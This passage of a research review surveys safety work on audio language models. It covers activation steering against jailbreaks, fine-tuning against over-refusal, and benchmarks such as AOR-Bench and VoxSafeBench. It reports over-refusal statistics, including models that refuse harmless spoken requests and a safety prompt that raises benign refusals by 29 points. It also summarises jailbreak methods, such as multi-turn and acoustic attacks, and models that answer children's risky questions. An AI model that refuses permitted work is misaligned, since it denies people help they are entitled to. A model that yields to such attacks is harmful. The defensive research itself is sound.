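In our example, the harmless questions at (1, 0) and (3, 0) differ only in their first number, so this step would change a refusal vector of (3, 4) to (0, 4). Steering would then no longer push activations in the direction in which harmless questions vary, which should make it less likely to disturb the model's answers to them. Without this step, attack success was about as low, but the model was worse at balancing refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones.

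Third, they add a tenth of the result to the activations whenever the model generates an answer:

$$h' = h + 0.1\,\hat v_\perp$$

In the example, the model's activations would shift by (0, 0.4). SARSteer adds the same vector to every request without trying to detect harmful ones, so any difference in its effect on harmful and harmless requests must come from how the rest of the model processes the shifted activations. As evidence that the method is selective, the paper reports that harmful requests align with the vector slightly more than harmless ones do. However, this alignment is measured before steering, so it doesn't show how much steering changes refusals.

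The vector also doesn't seem to depend much on harmful content. A version computed from harmless recordings lowered attack success on Figstep to 27.6% for Qwen2-Audio and 6.8% for Kimi-Audio. The standard version lowered Kimi-Audio's rate only to 10.0%.

### What SARSteer improves

On spoken AdvBench, SARSteer cut Qwen2-Audio's attack success rate from 2.9% to 0.6%, or from 15 harmful answers to 3. Kimi-Audio had none to remove. These are the Figstep results for six models, in percent. The balanced refusal rate rewards refusing harmful requests and answering their harmless twins:

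| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, SARSteer | Balanced rate, no defence | Balanced rate, SARSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6 | 10.8 | 70.2 | 80.0 |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6 | 10.0 | 61.4 | 88.8 |
| MiDashengLM | 12.8 | 0.0 | 57.2 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0 | 31.2 | 71.8 | 80.2 |
| Voxtral-Mini | 34.0 | 30.0 | 71.4 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2 | 5.2 | 95.3 | 94.0 |

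The gain for Qwen2-Audio is large and extends beyond FigStep, the only source used to derive the vector. Attack success fell from 27.5% to 13.4% on SORRY-Bench and from 48.8% to 18.0% on AJailBench. A written safety instruction from the FigStep project did about as well on the harmful requests, but it raised refusals of the harmless counterparts of the FigStep requests from 21.6% to 63.6%.

SARSteer helps the newer models in the last three rows much less. Voxtral-Mini's harmful answers fell from 85 to 75 out of 250 and Qwen3-Omni's from 18 to 13, but both drops could be due to chance. The tests used SARSteer's default strength of 0.1 for every model, and it may need different settings for each one.

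Kimi-Audio's balanced rate on AdvBench rose from 60.8% to 86.8%. This is odd because the method pushes towards refusal, and the model's main problem there was refusing harmless requests. The two vectors that Lin and colleagues consider failures also raised the rate, to 81.3% and 83.6%. The balanced rate relies on phrase matching, so part of the gain may reflect a change in wording. Having a model judge or a human check the harmless answers would help settle this.

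SARSteer did little harm to general ability. On AirBench, which has about 2,000 open questions on speech, music and other sounds, the average score out of 10 rose from 7.43 to 7.53 for Qwen2-Audio and fell from 7.20 to 7.10 for Kimi-Audio. But the method can't give a model the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In the base version of Qwen2-Audio, which had no instruction training, it cut attack success on AdvBench from 51.2% to 15.8%, but the balanced rate reached only 60.4%, where 50% means no distinction between the two.

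The tests against altered recordings are weak because the alterations made the undefended model safer. Computed changes to the sound lowered the attack success rate against undefended Qwen2-Audio on Figstep from 51.6% to 24.4%, apparently by making the speech harder to understand. Stronger attacks are possible, since Djanibekov and colleagues, who developed SPIRIT's activation patching, reached 79% against the same model. Reworded requests were more effective, succeeding 58% of the time against Kimi-Audio, and SARSteer reduced this to 10% in a test of 50 requests.

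### Does one direction capture refusal?

Both papers assume that one vector per layer is enough to represent refusal. In text models, this approximation works well for controlling refusal, although it is a poor description of how the models represent it.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found groups of up to five perpendicular directions that could be mixed in any positive proportions and still control refusal. They also found that removing one direction may weaken another in later layers, even if the two are perpendicular. After ruling out such interactions, they still found several directions that each affected refusal, and removing more of them had a larger effect in the model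 they tested.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, by Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions for different kinds typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed how it refused. Removing the safety direction was more selective, and left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on requests that were unsuitable for reasons other than safety.

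This makes SARSteer's second step important, because a stronger push towards refusal would normally affect harmless requests too. Conversely, *AOR-Bench* (2026) reports that steering audio models away from over-refusal can also lower their refusals of harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues found that steering along harmfulness and refusal directions had opposite effects in one of their tests on text models, so a vector that raises refusal does not necessarily improve a model's recognition of harm.

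Foo and Lee suggest the multiple directions as one explanation for why DeSTA2.5 kept refusing after they removed its main direction. But they removed it at only one layer at a time, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed it at every layer, so later layers may have restored the direction.

### Do the text and audio signals match?

The two papers suggest different answers, but only one directly measures how closely the text and audio refusal directions match. In Qwen2.5-Omni at layer 16, Foo and Lee found a cosine similarity of 0.76 between the two directions, an angle of about 40 degrees. On spoken requests, removing the text direction had 99% of the effect of removing the audio direction. On typed requests, removing the audio direction had 73% of the effect of removing the text direction. The recordings were word-for-word readings of the typed requests, but shared wording can't fully explain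 these results, because the effect was still 75% as large on 47 recordings of thoroughly reworded requests.

Lin and colleagues describe a large gap between text and audio, measured by centered kernel alignment. This measure is 1 when two sets of activations have the same internal pattern of similarities and close to 0 when the patterns are unrelated. The alignment between harmful requests and their harmless twins was 0.67 when both were typed and 0.06 when both were spoken. Both figures compare harmful with harmless requests within each channel, so they show that text and audio are organised differently but not whether their refusal directions match.

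Spoken and typed activations can be far apart even when the same direction separates forbidden from harmless questions in both. If speech shifted every activation in our example by (20, −10), the forbidden average would become (25, −6) and the harmless one (22, −10), and the difference would still be (3, 4). But the shift could still cause questions to be misclassified, because it would add 4 to every score. The average harmless question would score 5.2 when spoken, nearly as high as the average forbidden one when typed. A shift the other way would make forbidden spoken questions look harmless, which might explain why some models refuse only typed questions.

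Something like the first case happens with images. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, found that refusal directions from text also work on images, but that activations for images, safe or not, can lie towards the refusal side. At one layer of Gemma 3, steering made the model refuse 96.4% of safe images. Subtracting the average activation for randomly coloured images separated safe from unsafe ones much better. They didn't test audio, but researchers could try the same correction with recordings that contain no request. To resolve the disagreement about speech, researchers should also compute the text and audio directions in Qwen2-Audio, where steering with recordings seemed to fail, and add the audio direction with the sign that favours refusal.

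## Safety fine-tuning and the refusal of harmless spoken requests

A speech model that refused every request would score perfectly on spoken AdvBench but be useless, so anyone who strengthens a model's refusals also has to check how often it refuses harmless requests (over-refusal). Researchers have done this for several methods, with very different results. One form of fine-tuning raised over-refusal by less than one percentage point, while a short safety instruction raised it by 29 points on a different test.

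### Why one test isn't enough

Suppose we ask four models 100 forbidden questions about conjuring and 100 harmless ones about coin collecting. All the figures here are invented:

| Model | Forbidden questions declined | Harmless questions declined | Balanced rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines everything | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Answers everything | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Cautious | 98 | 40 | 79% |
| Discerning | 92 | 4 | 94% |

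The model that declines everything ranks first on the forbidden questions alone, while the one that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests ranks third. Lin and colleagues tested SARSteer with the balanced rate, which averages the share of forbidden questions declined and the share of harmless ones answered. This measure gives the two useless models the same low score.

However, the balanced rate gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. If one question in a thousand is forbidden, out of 100,000 questions the cautious model reveals 2 secrets and the discerning model reveals 8, but the cautious model also refuses about 36,000 more harmless questions. Preventing six leaks might justify those refusals if each secret could get people killed, but not if the secrets are card tricks. Papers should report both rates so that readers can weigh them for their own purposes.

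A test for over-refusal also needs harmless requests that a model might refuse. Almost any model will answer a question about the weather, so a test made of such questions would miss most over-refusal. *XSTest* and *OR-Bench*, two written tests discussed in *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), use prompts that are harmless in context but contain risky-looking language.

### How refusals spread to harmless requests

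Safety training can cause over-refusal even when every label in the training data is correct. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a study of text models, explains that a model learns to refuse in response to cues in its training examples, including harmless cues. If most forbidden questions in the data began with "How does the", a model might learn to refuse to answer "How does the mint make coins?"

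*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked safety fine-tuning in a small text model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and found that the model began to over-refuse early. Training on one prompt also changes the model's answers to prompts it treats as similar, and throughout fine-tuning it treated toxic prompts as similar to harmless ones that only looked toxic.

Speech could make a safety fine-tuned model more likely to refuse harmless requests. The Monash team's plots suggested that Qwen-Audio mixes harmful and harmless spoken questions. If so, training it to refuse the harmful ones may also make it refuse harmless ones.

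*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) divides existing remedies for over-refusal into methods that change the boundary between refusing and answering during training, and targeted interventions such as steering. The Monash team's remedy for speech models belongs to the first group.

### Moving harmful and harmless questions apart

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, trained Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni to represent harmful and harmless questions differently. They took 700 harmful questions from BeaverTails, a written safety dataset, choosing 50 from each of its 14 categories of harm. They then used GPT-4-Turbo to make a harmless version of each question by changing one to three words. In our example, "How does the vanishing coin trick work?" might become "How did the vanishing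 coin trick originate?" Google's text-to-speech software converted both versions to audio.

The training signal comes from the backbone's final internal state just before it generates the first word of an answer. The output layer multiplies each entry $v_p$ of this state by a fixed weight $w_p$ and adds the products to get a score for each possible word. In these models, a refusal usually opens with "I", as in "I'm sorry", so the score that matters is

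$$L_{\text{I}} = \sum_p w_p v_p$$

To find how Qwen-Audio represents refusal internally, the researchers played it the harmful recordings with a typed note asking it to refuse, because it didn't refuse the questions otherwise. They subtracted the model's internal state for each harmless twin from its state for the matching harmful recording, then averaged the differences over all 700 pairs. Some of the average difference could reflect the subject of the questions rather than refusal, so they kept only the entries that contributed most to the score for "I" and set the others to zero.

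Adding the remaining change, $\Delta^s$, to the original state for a harmful question gives a target state, and subtracting it does the same for a harmless one. Here is an example with three invented entries:

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Score for "I" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for "I" | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | |
| Average change | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | |
| Change kept | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | |
| Forbidden question, original state | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.15 |
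| Forbidden question, target | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.15 |
| Harmless twin, original state | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| Harmless twin, target | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −1.35 |

The model then trains to produce the target states. With $V_\theta(d)$ for its state on recording $d$ and $\theta_0$ for its original weights, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_d \big\|V_\theta(d) - V^{\text{target}}(d)\big\|^2 + \|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

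The last term penalizes changes to the weights and is meant to stop the model from forgetting other abilities or refusing too often. The researchers froze the audio encoders and adapted the backbones with LoRA, which took about 35 minutes on two GPUs.

Yang and colleagues call the method unsupervised because it needs no written answers, but it needs every question labeled as harmful or harmless. Those labels give it an advantage over SARSteer, which adds the same vector to every request.

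### What the training gained and cost

The researchers tested the models on the benchmark from *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, using the per-attempt rate. They also tried four kinds of supervised fine-tuning. The one that did best overall trains only the first word of the answer, with "I" as the target for a harmful question and the original model's first word for its harmless twin. The table compares it with representation reshaping. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates in percent, and the last is a helpfulness score out of 10 for spoken conversation:

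| Model and training | Spoken, with typed instruction | Typed only | Spoken only | Over-refusal (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio, original | 56.65 | 19.49 | – | 1.14 | 6.03 |
| Supervised, first word | 7.60 | 3.77 | – | 7.83 | 5.56 |
| Reshaping | 7.54 | 0.46 | – | 2.51 | 5.43 |
| Qwen2-Audio, original | 28.11 | 10.93 | 6.17 | 1.31 | 6.86 |
| Supervised, first word | 2.63 | 1.43 | 1.31 | 10.11 | 6.83 |
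| Reshaping | 5.94 | 2.80 | 2.40 | 2.06 | 6.83 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, original | 10.00 | 13.09 | 8.63 | 1.66 | 5.59 |
| Supervised, first word | 2.23 | 2.57 | 1.54 | 6.17 | 5.24 |
| Reshaping | 2.06 | 2.69 | 1.66 | 2.17 | 5.53 |

Reshaping made all three models much safer with every kind of input they accept, even though the training always used speech with typed text. Qwen-Audio doesn't accept speech without typed text. Over-refusal rose by an average of 0.88 percentage points with reshaping and 6.67 with the supervised method. The choice between the two methods is less clear for Qwen2-Audio, because the supervised version gave fewer than half as many harmful answers as the reshaped version to spoken questions with a typed instruction.

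The other supervised methods show how easily this training can go wrong. The most ordinary one trained on complete answers to 1,400 questions from the part of BeaverTails labelled safe. It raised Qwen2.5-Omni's attack success rate on spoken questions with an instruction from 10% to 34%. Some of the training questions were harmless, so the damage may resemble what Roh and colleagues found after fine-tuning on harmless audio. Another method taught the models to stop and refuse after starting a harmful answer. It cut Qwen-Audio's attack success rate to 0.34%, but the model then refused 85% of the harmless questions.

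When the researchers trained the first word with randomly chosen harmless questions instead of the harmless twins, over-refusal was 6.2 points higher on average. A twin shares most of its words with the harmful question, so the model can't tell them apart just by whether the subject is alarming.

Much of the benefit for Qwen2-Audio depended on the penalty. Without it, attack success rates barely changed, but over-refusal was 9.14%, nearly as high as with the supervised method. Yang and colleagues also applied the penalty to the supervised methods, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the gap. But its strength relative to the rest of the loss probably differed between methods, and adjusting it for each method might narrow the gap.

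The 0.88 figure is also somewhat favourable, because the researchers chose how many entries of the change to keep for each model after comparing results on the benchmark. They kept fewer for Qwen2-Audio because its over-refusal was rising. If they had given it the same setting as the other two models, the average increase would have been about 1.5 points. This is still low, but their harmless questions seem easy. The original Qwen2-Audio refused 1.3% of them, whereas Lin and colleagues, using phrase matching, counted refusals for 21.6% of their harmless twins.

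### Requests that background sound makes harmless

Tests made by reading written questions aloud also leave out harmless requests that only make sense with sound. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) included tasks such as deciding whether a recording was fake. GPT-4o refused almost every time, so its accuracy was 1.57% on one of three such tasks and 0% on the other two. The study suggests that OpenAI may have trained the model to refuse deepfake detection.

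*AOR-Bench*, from June 2026, tests whether models take background sound into account. Each recording pairs a request that sounds harmful with background sound that gives it an innocent explanation. In our example, someone asks how the vanishing coin trick works while a teacher leads a class of apprentice magicians in the background.

The Penn State researchers who built it wrote scripts for 50 scenes involving farming, cooking, emergencies, games, shows or sports. They used Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, to turn the scripts into videos and kept only the sound. Gemini 3 generated harmful-sounding lines for each scene, people revised them, and four language models voted on whether each line was harmless in its setting. Speech software then converted ten lines per scene to audio, giving 500 requests. Varying the speaker's gender, emotion and speed brought the total to 3,000 recordings.

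Three people checked 50 of the requests. They judged 92.0% of the spoken lines harmful on their own and 95.3% of the complete recordings harmless. The pairs are therefore mostly valid, but a test that treats every line without its background as harmful will count some reasonable answers as failures.

The benchmark combines the share of harmful requests refused, $T$, and the over-refusal rate, $O$, in one score:

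$$\text{MB} = \frac{2\,T\,(1-O)}{T + (1-O)}$$

A model that refuses everything scores zero, instead of the 50% it would get on the balanced rate. These are the results for the 12 models in percent, with the middle column worked out from the other two:

| Model | Refused with harmless background | Refused without background | MB score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 66.2 | 82.6 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 48.8 | 68.8 | 58.7 |
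| MiMo-V2-Omni | 45.4 | 56.8 | 55.7 |
| Step-Audio-2 | 44.2 | 56.0 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 43.8 | 55.6 | 55.9 |
| GPT-Audio | 42.8 | 41.6 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2 | 38.2 | 48.2 | 54.2 |
| Kimi-Audio | 30.0 | 90.4 | 78.9 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 26.8 | 63.6 | 68.1 |
| GPT-Audio-mini | 20.2 | 26.0 | 39.2 |
| MiMo-Audio | 18.0 | 41.2 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 17.8 | 83.4 | 82.8 |

One of the four conclusions in *AOR-Bench* is that over-refusal is widespread. The first column of figures supports this, though the rates may be somewhat inflated. The model judge counted statements of inability as refusals, so a response saying that the recording was unintelligible would also raise the rate.

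The second conclusion is that models make too little use of the background. This is clearest in GPT-Audio, which refused about as often with the background as without it. Adding a typed description of the scene lowered over-refusal in every model. Prompting models to work through the background and the request before answering also helped, cutting GPT-Audio's over-refusal from 43.0% to 18.0%. This suggests that GPT-Audio can hear the setting but doesn't normally use it. However, the prompt strongly encourages the model to find an innocent explanation, and the study doesn't report whether it also made models answer more harmful requests.

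The third conclusion is that models balance the two kinds of error differently, with Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio doing best. Their high scores may have another explanation. Qwen2-Audio refused 83% of the lines alone but only 18% with background sound, and the Monash team had found that meaningless noise could change its refusals. The background may therefore have disrupted its refusals without improving its understanding of the lines. Playing the same lines over an unrelated background would help to distinguish these explanations, but the benchmark has no such control.

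A model also shouldn't rely too much on background sound, because anyone can add it to a recording. It may be right to refuse a seriously dangerous request even when the background sound is reassuring.

The researchers compared system prompts that told the models to be helpful, to understand the request carefully, or to follow strict ethical guidelines. The ethical prompt generally produced the most refusals of harmless requests, in some cases 100%, though MiMo-Audio hardly changed. Asking for careful understanding helped some models but made others refuse more.

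Changes in the voice had no consistent effect on over-refusal. The rate was 49.8% with male voices and 41.8% with female ones for Qwen3-Omni, and 48.1% and 41.7% for MiMo-V2-Omni. Faster speech made Gemini 2.5 refuse more and MiMo-V2-Omni refuse less. Emotion changed Gemini 2.5's over-refusal rate by less than three points. The differences between male and female voices are large enough to be worth testing again, but these results don't show that models in general treat men's and women's requests differently.

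The researchers also tried steering three open models away from refusal, but this lowered their MB scores.

### What two defences cost on plain requests

A safety instruction requires no training and is easy to add, so its effect on harmless requests is especially important. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, from May 2026, tested one alongside VoiceShield, a classifier that blocks suspicious recordings before they reach the model. The study played 100 harmful and 100 benign requests from JailbreakBench, a written test set, in a synthetic voice to ten open models, with no typed request. The benign requests, such as one for a joke letter telling a friend that they have won the lottery, come close to sensitive subjects, which makes them a harder test of over-refusal than JALMBench's general-knowledge questions.

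Without a defence, 7.1% of the plain harmful recordings received a harmful answer, and the models already refused 17.1% of the benign ones. Here are the results for each model, in percent:

| Model | Harmful answers: no defence | VoiceShield | Safety instruction | Benign refused: no defence | VoiceShield | Safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22 | 13 | 0 | 6 | 23 | 53 |
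| Voxtral-Small | 19 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 14 | 51 |
| MiDashengLM | 13 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 22 | 14 |
| MOSS-Audio-8B | 7 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 25 | 59 |
| Voxtral-Mini | 6 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 25 | 29 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2 | 1 | 0 | 24 | 33 | 62 |
| DeSTA2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 29 | 52 |
| MOSS-Audio-4B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 56 | 73 | 75 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 26 | 26 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 37 | 40 |
| Average | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

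The models that gave the most harmful answers also refused few benign requests, so there is a trade-off, but models that give similarly few harmful answers can differ widely in how many benign requests they refuse. Without a defence, Fun-Audio-Chat gave no harmful answers and refused 14% of the benign requests, while MOSS-Audio-4B gave one harmful answer and refused 56%. These two models would score almost equally on a test that used only harmful requests.

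On plain requests, VoiceShield prevented 27 harmful answers out of 1,000 but caused 136 additional refusals of benign requests, and the safety instruction prevented 68 but caused 290. The instruction caused these refusals even though it explicitly told models to answer benign requests normally, including those about sensitive topics. MiDashengLM with the instruction was the only case in which harmful answers fell by more percentage points than refusals of benign requests rose.

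Roh and colleagues had earlier success with a system prompt but didn't report over-refusal. A differently worded prompt made the original Audio Flamingo 3 refuse 53% of benign requests here, so theirs may have caused similar over-refusal.

The defences are easier to justify when people disguise their requests or alter recordings. Across plain requests and five kinds of attack, VoiceShield lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 24.5% to 16.5%, and the instruction lowered it to 6.4%. A provider that expects many attacks might reasonably accept more refusals than one whose users mostly ask ordinary questions.

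Neither defence adds much delay. VoiceShield takes 0.136 seconds to check a recording. For requests that every model refused, it cut the average total time from 2.79 to 1.96 seconds because blocked recordings never reach the model. For requests that every model answered, the average rose from 6.35 to 6.57 seconds. The safety instruction appeared to shorten the average for answered requests to 4.45 seconds, but that figure covers only the two requests that all ten models still answered.

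The labels are fairly reliable. A model judge decided whether each answer was harmful or a refusal, and four graduate students checked samples of its decisions. Cohen's kappa was 0.858 for harmful answers and 0.813 for refusals of benign requests. The disagreements could shift individual rates by a few points, which is too little to explain a 29-point rise in over-refusal.

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* didn't test any defence that involves training. Running the reshaped Qwen2.5-Omni on the same 100 benign requests would easily show whether its half-point rise in over-refusal holds on harder questions.

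## VoxSafeBench: when the risk lies in the voice or the setting

Most of the tests so far used requests whose words are harmful or at least sound harmful. Other requests use harmless words and are risky only because of who is asking or who else can hear the answer. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) tests both kinds with 22 tasks in English and Chinese. Its first tier covers risks from the words, and its second covers risks from the speaker or the surroundings.

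One question in the second tier is "How do I use a power drill to make holes in the wall?" Under the benchmark, a model should give an adult instructions, but if a child asks in the same words, it should recognize that the speaker is a child and suggest getting an adult to help. GPT-4o-Audio simply answered every question of this kind asked in a child's voice.

### When the words are harmful

For the first tier, Wang and colleagues adapted harmful requests from earlier sets, including Figstep, SORRY-Bench and Do-Not-Answer, so a high refusal rate doesn't just reflect familiarity with AdvBench. They also tried attacks that disguise a request in one message (single-turn) or build up to it over a conversation (multi-turn). These are the refusal rates in English, in percent. "Thinking" versions write out their reasoning before they answer:

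| Model | Plain, typed | Plain, spoken | Single-turn attack, typed | Single-turn attack, spoken | Multi-turn attack, typed | Multi-turn attack, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4 | 98.5 | 78.0 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 44.2 |
| MiMo-Audio | 93.3 | 94.3 | 22.5 | 45.6 | 7.5 | 27.7 |
| MiMo-Audio, thinking | 94.4 | 95.3 | 13.5 | 23.6 | 11.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0 | 98.2 | 43.6 | 44.2 | 12.5 | 19.2 |
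| Qwen3-Omni, thinking | 98.6 | 98.4 | 29.2 | 30.9 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | – | 97.0 | – | 20.2 | – | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 | 92.2 | 17.4 | 47.7 | 12.5 | 24.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5 | 92.1 | 24.3 | 29.4 | 10.8 | 10.0 |

Every model refused plain requests nearly as often in speech as in text, or more often. The largest fall in English was 0.9 percentage points, while Gemini 3 Pro's refusal rate rose by almost ten points. Varying the speakers and backgrounds lowered the spoken refusal rates by at most 0.7 points in English and 3.4 in Chinese. These results are far better than the worst from 2024, but Wang and colleagues chose models known for understanding audio well, so weaker models may still refuse much less often in speech.

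Multi-turn attacks removed most of these refusals. The seven models that accept text refused an average of 16% of these attacks when typed and 22% when spoken. Wang and colleagues suggest that models respond more helpfully to text, which leads to longer and more harmful answers. The models may also have failed to follow some spoken attacks, as probably happened with JALMBench's long recordings. The model judge counted harmless deflections as refusals, so a model that misunderstood an attack could look safe.

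Recognizing an attack didn't guarantee a refusal. When asked to classify the typed single-turn attacks in English, Gemini 3 Flash labeled 78.4% of them unsafe, but it refused only 17.4% when asked to respond.

### The same harmful request in another voice

A speaker's tone shouldn't change how a model answers a harmful request. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does, using the 520 AdvBench requests. The team used text-to-speech software to record each one in a neutral voice and in five emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness) at three intensities, which gave 8,320 recordings. They kept a recording only if at least three listeners agreed on its emotion and intensity.

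The study measured unsafe responses in two ways. The non-refusal rate is the share of answers without a stock refusal phrase. The unsafe rate is the share that GPT-4o judged to follow the request and contain harmful information. Here are five of the ten models, in percent, with spoken results averaged over the six ways of speaking:

| Model | Not refused, typed | Not refused, spoken | Unsafe, typed | Unsafe, spoken | Unsafe, safest to least safe emotion |
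|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.96 | 4.98 | 2.31 | 1.84 | 1.15 to 2.76 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.92 | 9.94 | 1.35 | 3.39 | 2.76 to 4.81 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 1.15 | 10.13 | 1.15 | 4.88 | 3.14 to 8.01 |
| SALMONN-7B | 19.81 | 86.95 | 23.65 | 28.12 | 21.73 to 34.23 |
| SALMONN-13B | 30.38 | 75.19 | 48.46 | 73.55 | 70.77 to 81.03 |

The two measures can lead to different conclusions. Speech raised SALMONN-7B's non-refusal rate by 67 points but its unsafe rate by less than five. With angry speech, this model had its highest non-refusal rate, 91.28%, but almost its lowest unsafe rate, 22.31%, so anger would have been wrongly identified as the most dangerous emotion using phrase matching. The non-refusal rate was higher in speech for nine of the ten models, but the unsafe rate was higher for only six.

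Feng and colleagues conclude that safety varies substantially with emotion. That is true of MiniCPM-o and the two SALMONN models, but for the other relatively safe models the unsafe rate varied by about two points or less. The most dangerous emotion differed between models.

Their results only weakly support their further claim that medium intensity is often the most dangerous. In the emotion where each model was least safe, medium intensity was worst for five of the ten models, low for two and high for two, and one showed no difference. Some of the five differences were tiny, such as DeSTA2.5's seven harmful answers at medium intensity against six at low. The largest effects contradict the claim. MiniCPM-o gave harmful answers to 16.92% of intensely angry requests and 3.65% of moderately angry ones, and SALMONN-13B was safest at medium intensity.

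Other changes in delivery have equally mixed effects. In *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) varied emphasis, speed, pitch, accent, vocal emotion and background noise to make 20 altered versions of each of 4,700 questions from AdvBench and three other sets. (The paper says 250 questions came from AdvBench, but the total is 4,700 only if all 520 are included.) They counted an answer as harmful if Llama Guard 3 flagged it and it was more than 50 words long.

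On the openly harmful questions, Qwen2-Audio's attack success rate was 16.8% with unaltered speech, and 19 of the 20 alterations lowered it. SALMONN-13B's rate started at 31.3%, and the alterations' effects ranged from a 22.9-point drop to a 28.6-point increase. GPT-4o-Audio, tested on a smaller set, started at a rate of 0.7%, and no alteration raised it by more than 1.5 points.

When Cheng and colleagues tried 32 altered versions of each question and counted an attack as successful if any version worked, the success rate rose from 13.3% to 48.8% for Qwen2-Audio and from 0.7% to 8.4% for GPT-4o-Audio. Some of that increase must come from the extra attempts, and playing the unaltered recording 32 times would have shown how much. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* also found severe worst-case weaknesses in tests of many acoustic variations.

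### When the words are harmless

Unlike the first tier, the second requires the answer to change with the voice or the surroundings. The speaker may be a child, sound angry or slur their words. The background may include, for example, a child nearby, an extremist anthem or a dangerous scene.

For most of these tests, a model judge sorts the responses into direct answers, answers with a warning, refusals or redirections, and responses that are broken or miss the point. The safety awareness rate is the share of responses that mention the relevant cue and then warn or decline. Before each test, the tested model received a written reminder that the voice and background might matter, so the results are probably better than they would be in ordinary use.

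To check whether the models had heard the cue, Wang and colleagues also played the same recordings with a direct question, such as whether the voice was a child's or an adult's. In this table, the first figure is the share of cues recognised when asked and the second is the safety awareness rate, both in percent:

| Model | Child's voice | Child in background | Slurred speech | Angry voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
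| Kimi-Audio | 1.3 / 0.3 | 43.0 / 1.5 | 72.4 / 1.4 | 10.0 / 1.3 |
| MiMo-Audio | 1.0 / 4.0 | 3.0 / 1.5 | 6.1 / 11.3 | 6.0 / 0.0 |
| MiMo-Audio, thinking | 9.5 / 2.0 | 33.3 / 6.5 | 28.6 / 11.3 | 18.0 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 90.0 / 0.5 | 91.5 / 0.5 | 61.2 / 12.6 | 44.0 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni, thinking | 92.0 / 18.5 | 96.0 / 49.3 | 81.6 / 25.9 | 48.0 / 1.3 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 57.5 / 0.0 | 39.1 / 0.0 | 92.8 / 2.7 | 26.7 / 0.0 |
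| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.4 / 49.3 | 64.0 / 32.8 | 90.0 / 40.3 | 32.0 / 20.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.1 / 39.5 | 84.5 / 42.5 | 92.5 / 76.1 | 64.3 / 16.3 |

Gemini 3 Flash had the best result for children's voices, at 49.3%, but this figure overstates how safely it responded. In more than three quarters of the responses counted in that figure, the model warned the child and then gave the instructions anyway. It declined or redirected only about 11% of the children's questions, and Gemini 3 Pro about 15%.

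Other researchers have found similar problems. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which tests assistants that receive video as well as speech, Qwen2.5-Omni gave unsafe responses to 70.3% of 290 questions asked in one synthetic child's voice. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) presents a child-safety test that uses the same text in children's and adults' voices. It argues that speech models have a chance to protect children because they can hear the user, but that they make too little use of vocal cues.

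GPT-4o-Audio's results may partly reflect a deliberate choice by OpenAI to train it not to comment on speakers, though this is a guess. The model recognised slurred speech 92.8% of the time but took it into account in only 2.7% of its responses. It was also by far the most likely to refuse when Wang and colleagues asked models to infer private facts, such as health or income, from a voice. Safety tests conflict on this point. Microsoft's test for Phi-4-Multimodal treated guessing a speaker's age as a risk, whereas VoxSafeBench requires models to notice when a speaker is a child.

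### Three ways to fail

A model that gives a child drill instructions may have failed to detect that the speaker was a child, detected it but not adjusted the answer, or lacked the information that a child needs a different answer. Wang and colleagues first ruled out a simpler explanation, that the requests themselves were unsafe. A text model and then a person checked that an adult in a quiet room could reasonably expect a direct answer to each request.

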